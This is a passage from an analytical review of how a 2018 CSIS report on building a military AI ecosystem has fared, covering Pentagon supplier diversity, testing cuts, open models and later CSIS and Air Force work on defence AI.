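Dependence on these companies gives the Pentagon a new reason to follow the report's advice to use a range of suppliers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered the Pentagon to stop using the model and allowed six months for the change, which suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly everywhere. Having several suppliers was mainly a way to find good technology in 2018, but it now also reduces the harm from losing one.

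To insure against losing a model, the Pentagon needs at least two that can do the same job, both approved for the same classified networks, and software that staff can move from one to the other. Fifty contracts with small firms would add little protection if all the firms built their products on the same model. Duplication also costs money, since testers have to check each model separately. Even with two models, laboratories that rent computers from the same cloud company could fail together.

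Open models are another option. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so a customer can run a copy on its own computers and keep it if the supplier withdraws. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) argued that such models could help the Pentagon buy AI competitively and maintain it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) urged the government to encourage secure American open models rather than leave that market to Chinese companies.

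The government has partly carried out this recommendation. Through the four contracts, the Pentagon buys from several laboratories, and its GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models to 3 million personnel. A stricter test is whether a unit that lost its main model could be working normally again within weeks. In August 2026, Steckler was still urging the Pentagon to invest in smaller, specialised companies, including foreign ones, and to drop failures quickly.

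### Early research

Companies have little reason to fund research that few customers will pay for, such as work on small drones that can navigate while an enemy jams their GPS signal. Steckler reports that navigation by camera works poorly in low visibility. The best methods combine several kinds of sensor, but each sensor adds weight and uses power that a small drone can't spare.

A steady budget for problems that companies neglect, separate from spending on commercial AI, would show that the government had followed this recommendation. It is impossible to judge whether the government has done enough, because headline totals for military AI combine the two kinds of spending, and the 2026 strategy's emphasis on the newest commercial models is little guide to support for neglected work. The government had started before CSIS advised it to. In September 2018, the Pentagon's research agency,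 DARPA, announced a $2 billion programme for new AI methods.

### Testing and reliability

Many government uses of AI require more reliability than commercial uses do, so Hunter and colleagues asked the government to develop tools for establishing that an AI system is reliable. At the report's launch, Sparrow called for "a much more aggressive experimentation program" to support both development and evaluation. This work would be complete when testers could predict where a model will fail and had enough staff to check it before troops relied on it.

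The Pentagon has made some progress on methods, including the model cards and data cards that its 2025 testing guidebook recommends.

The Pentagon has since cut its testing staff instead of expanding it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 people to 46. In January 2026 he said the department would treat barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also authorised a special team to waive requirements not set by statute. The team can't cancel the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons programmes, but that protection doesn't cover the many AI tools that are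 too small to count as major programmes.

Hegseth has a point about delay. A rule written for a finished product can hold up an update that fixes a known fault, and a program that drafts routine letters doesn't need as much scrutiny as a missile defence system. But waiving slow tests doesn't replace them with better ones. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and spend more on test environments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Steckler argues that gutting the testing capacity could endanger soldiers and slow adoption, because troops won't use systems they don't trust. The recommendation has been partly carried out, and the staff cuts have made it harder to finish.

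### Organisation, protection and allies

Hunter and colleagues wanted the government to structure its organisations around the mix of technical and mission knowledge that AI projects need. The government has partly done this. The Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Under the 2026 strategy, that office supports the seven projects, each with its own leader who is answerable for results. A better test is whether the units using AI have their own technical staff, and Steckler was still asking the Pentagon to recruit such people as warfighters, not just for headquarters.

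The report also urged the government to protect private AI companies from attack and from harmful investment, such as a foreign investor buying into a start-up to obtain its technology. Congress had already widened the government's power to review such deals in August 2018. DCSA separately checks the ownership of companies that want classified work, and it now aims to finish 90% of these checks within 14 days, though faster checks help only if the agency still finds the dangerous investors. The government has partly met the request on investment. Outsiders can't judge how well it has protected companies from attack, because companies don't disclose every theft.

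The report advised the US government to start with allies that already share objectives, equipment and data agreements. A model trained on one air force's engine records is more likely to work for another air force that flies the same aircraft. In September 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center brought 13 countries together in an AI Partnership for Defense. Progress should be judged by whether two countries' forces train or use a model on shared data, but governments publish too little about such arrangements for outsiders to tell.

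The report's call for ethical standards has been partly met. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2026 strategy tells officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts so that suppliers can't add restrictions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such restrictions. Under these contracts, the limits on military AI depend on the law and on how strictly the Pentagon applies its own principles.

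## How the framework was carried into later work

Many later documents on military AI list people, data and computers, as the CSIS study did. This is weak evidence that their writers had read the study, because anyone who asks what a machine-learning project needs is likely to come up with a similar list. For example, the Department of Defense's 2019 paper *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* called for "a whole ecosystem" resting on people, data, technological infrastructure and organisational design.

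An explicit citation is better evidence because it proves that the later writer knew the report, though not that the report changed the writer's mind. A shared author makes continuity likely, since people reuse their own ideas. If a later work has neither, distinctive wording can still be evidence of a link. Two writers may both mention data, but they are unlikely to independently choose the phrase "capturing, handling, and exploiting data", which Hunter and colleagues used in 2018.

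### Sheppard's changing list

Sheppard used that phrase again in her 2019 article for The Hill, which cited the CSIS report. She wrote that a new executive order on AI and the Pentagon's AI strategy "rightly advance" the ecosystem idea that she and her colleagues had presented. The article doesn't show that the government got the idea from CSIS. The Pentagon dated its strategy 2018, so officials were probably writing it while Hunter's group was finishing the study.

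Her definition in The Hill follows the original closely, but it replaces "digital capability" with "digital infrastructure" and omits the knowledgeable managers whom the study had named alongside the workforce. She still advised leaders to value the technical staff they hired. She then proposed that agencies prove they were serious by investing in the workforce and data management and by buying software faster.

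In July 2019 she argued more sharply against concentrating on algorithms. She wrote in FedTech's *Agencies Must Learn How to Unleash the Potential of AI* (2019) that the AI race would be won by the country that made AI work best for its goals and values, rather than the one with the best algorithms.

By September the list had changed. In CSIS's *Fly-Fight-AI*, a commentary on the Air Force's first AI strategy, Sheppard described the ecosystem as people, computing infrastructure, data and policies. She had split digital capability into infrastructure and data because she considered both equally necessary, and she criticised the Air Force for making no explicit commitment to renew its computers and networks. The Pentagon was also still deciding on JEDI, a large cloud computing contract, and she feared the delay would push each service into building its own system. An organisation that tracks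 "digital capability" as one item can report progress on its data while its computers remain too old to use that data.

The September list omits trust and investment. Money still mattered to her argument, since she valued the strategy largely as a guide for the coming budget decisions. She also praised the Air Force for planning to use open-source software, which many in the Pentagon had distrusted because they equated security with secrecy and a single supplier. She was listing what the Air Force had recognised, so the omissions may not mean that she had changed her own theory.

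Sheppard revised the framework more fully in her 2020 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, where she defined the ecosystem as technology, people, computing infrastructure, data and policy.

| Element | 2018 study | The Hill, 2019 | Air Force commentary, 2019 | Council on Foreign Relations brief, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Workforce and managers | Workforce | People | People |
| Data and computing | One item | One item | Two items | Two items |
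| Trust, security and reliability | Separate item | Separate item | Not listed | Mostly under technology |
| Money | Joined with policy | Joined with policy | Not listed | Discussed outside the list |
| Policy | Joined with money | Joined with money | Separate item | Separate item |
| AI technology | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Separate item |

Sheppard argued that AI was immature and that the Pentagon bought it as though it were finished, without a system for testing its security. Adding technology to the ecosystem, with testing under it, reminds buyers to examine the product as well as the organisation receiving it. But the addition blurs the original claim that organisations neglected the supports around an algorithm, because someone can now call the ecosystem "underdeveloped" when only the algorithm is weak.

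She also asked every Pentagon organisation with a stake in AI to demonstrate a return on the money it received. She expected that as the excitement faded, the department would have to justify its AI spending to itself, Congress and the public. At the time, none of them could tell how many AI projects existed or what they cost. She wanted the department to choose measures of success and routinely collect the data for them. Showing a return is harder for an ecosystem than for a single program. If the Air Force cleans up its maintenance records, ten later projects may benefit, but no single project's return would cover the cost of the cleanup.

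The brief repeats the study's advice on hiring, clearances, software buying and research that companies neglect. Sheppard adds a separate pay scale for technical staff, modelled on financial regulators' pay scales, and research into defeating an enemy's AI. Her recommendations leave out small data science firms, allies and the protection of private companies. The brief doesn't name the 2018 study, so the evidence of continuity is the shared author, the term "AI ecosystem" and the overlapping advice.

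### What Hunter and Sheppard did next

Hunter stayed at CSIS for some time and co-wrote an August 2019 report on buying software-defined systems. According to his CSIS biography, he was assistant secretary of the Air Force for acquisition, technology and logistics from February 2022 to January 2025. His official Air Force biography from that period states that he was responsible for more than 550 programmes and over $60 billion a year. He now runs a consultancy and is a non-resident senior adviser at CSIS.

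Sheppard became a special assistant to the deputy secretary of defense. According to her official Pentagon biography, her work there included digital modernisation, the digital workforce and the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). She later joined the CDAO as director of its Advanced Command and Control Accelerator, which supplies data services and applications for commanding forces across the military branches and with allies. The biography gives this as her post, but the CDAO's *Leadership* page does not list her.

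Both of them had the opportunity to act on the report, but their job titles aren't proof that they did. Hunter was responsible for much more than AI, and a special assistant works on decisions that other people also shape. A memo, budget request or piece of testimony that drew on the study would be much stronger evidence.

### Later CSIS papers on defence AI

CSIS later published three papers that take up parts of the same problem. Other teams at the think tank wrote them, with no authors in common with the 2018 study, and none mentions it in the main text. Their only connections to the study are their publisher and their similar arguments.

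Gregory Allen wrote a 2023 CSIS paper on six questions that managers of military AI programmes should be able to answer. He had previously led AI policy work at the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop (2023). For the paper, he held a private roundtable and drew on dozens of interviews, many anonymous, with people from the Pentagon, allied countries and companies. He concluded that a useful military AI system needs six inputs: mission, data, computing infrastructure, technical talent, user feedback and budget.

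Mission and user feedback are the new items. Allen explained the mission item with the example of a car factory that can make 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. If AI triples the output of wheels, the factory still makes only 10 cars, because engines are the bottleneck. An air force could build an excellent AI ecosystem and use it on a task that isn't holding the force back. The 2018 definition has no item that would prevent this mistake, though the study's advice to employ people who know the mission might.

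Allen also thought that failure on any one input could make a programme fail. If a programme has an 80% chance of getting each of the six inputs right, and those chances are independent, its chance of getting all six right is about 26% (0.8⁶). A manager who accepts Allen's view should look for the weakest input before improving the ones that already work.

Allen differed from the earlier CSIS work most on the cause of the trouble. The 2018 project attributed it to underinvestment, whereas Allen gave more weight to the Pentagon's own rules. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a Pentagon network, and getting one routinely takes 6 to 18 months, a wait that more spending on data would not shorten. An official who grants these approvals told CSIS that wrongly approving software was more dangerous to a career than wrongly rejecting it.

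For contrast, Allen described two volunteer engineers in Ukraine who built a program for spotting camouflaged targets and had soldiers using it within weeks. The case shows how fast a small team can move when it works directly with its users, but it is less useful for deciding how to protect the Pentagon's 15,000 networked environments, which are under constant attack. Allen also left testing outside the scope of his paper, so his six inputs include nothing equivalent to the trust and reliability part of the 2018 framework.

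Masao Dahlgren's 2024 CSIS paper on open models, also based on roundtables and interviews, concerns the companies that supply AI. Dahlgren argued that the high cost of training large models pushes the industry to consolidate into a few big firms, as shipbuilding and aerospace had already done. If the Pentagon builds a system on an open model, other companies can compete to retrain and maintain it. He compared access to a model's inner workings with access to the technical data for an aircraft. When the Army chose a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open, modular design.

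Hunter's group had also wanted a wide range of suppliers, but mainly because nobody knew where the next breakthrough would come from. Dahlgren was more concerned with who could repair a system years after the Pentagon bought it. He used "ecosystem" to mean the market of model developers, which is much closer to the study's national sense of the word than to its list of what one organisation needs. He acknowledged a weakness in his case, which is that well-funded organisations had made many of the competitive open models. Open models may therefore widen the choice of maintenance firms more than the choice of developers. He called his evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to record where it used open models and how they affected costs.

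Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan returned to testing in December 2025 with CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, which counted studies of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Studies of language-model benchmarks rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% of the total concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. The count came from a simple search of a public repository, so it would miss classified tests and other unpublished Pentagon work. It is good evidence of a gap in public research, but weaker evidence of a gap in what the Pentagon itself knows.

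Jensen and Atalan's main proposal was the "uplift study", which compares how well people do the same task with and without AI. Suppose analysts find 60 of 100 hidden vehicles unaided and 70 with a model's help. The uplift is 10 vehicles, even if the model finds 85 when engineers test it alone. The analysts may be ignoring good suggestions or spending too long checking bad ones, and testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. At the 2018 launch, Sparrow had worried about establishing how rarely a system fails. Jensen and Atalan also asked whether a system that works makes its users better at their jobs.

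Measuring uplift could provide part of the proof that Sheppard had asked for in 2020, though not in dollars. Jensen and Atalan pointed out that a company can put a price on a solved programming problem, while a military plan has to balance the risk to troops against the mission and changing intelligence. They suggested measures such as decision time saved and errors avoided. Their commentary was partly a pitch for their own CSIS project to build such tests, but the Pentagon could run an uplift study without them.

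### The Air Force's 2026 strategy

In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which lists "Build the enterprise AI ecosystem" as one of five aims. The other four concern data, culture, faster adoption, and assurance (checks on security and reliability). The ecosystem aim is narrower than its title suggests. The Air Force promises common, approved pipelines for developing, testing and deploying models, which would mostly fall under digital capability in the 2018 framework. The strategy also refers to a data ecosystem, a "talent management ecosystem" and an ecosystem of outside partners, so the word alone is weak evidence of where the plan came from.

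The plan covers most of the 2018 framework. The Air Force warns against leaving AI to the IT department, because a project also needs people who understand the work it is meant to improve. Hunter and colleagues had made the same point about domain expertise. The plan also fills the gap that Sheppard found in 2019, with commitments to cloud computing and to systems that can run on aircraft or in places with poor connections. The plan is vague about money. Officials are to take shared AI needs through the budget process, but the plan contains no sums and leaves delivery details to a later document.

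The Air Force departs furthest from the 2018 study on the question of trust. Like Hunter's group, it wants better methods of checking reliability, but it also wants testers to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". Matching testing to the mission's risk is sensible, but the Air Force has also told the board overseeing its AI to turn from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", which gives the board a reason to settle for less evidence. The Air Force also gives priority to the leading AI laboratories as suppliers, whereas Hunter's group specifically included small and medium-sized firms.

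The Air Force's plan resembles the CSIS study but has no other link to it. Its footnotes cite the White House's 2025 AI plan and the Pentagon strategies of 2023 and 2026, but nothing by CSIS. Hunter had left the Air Force 15 months before the plan came out. Sheppard urged agencies in 2019 to treat data as "a strategic asset", and the Air Force now promises to do so. But the Pentagon's 2020 data strategy, which Allen quotes, uses the same words and is a much likelier source for an Air Force planner.
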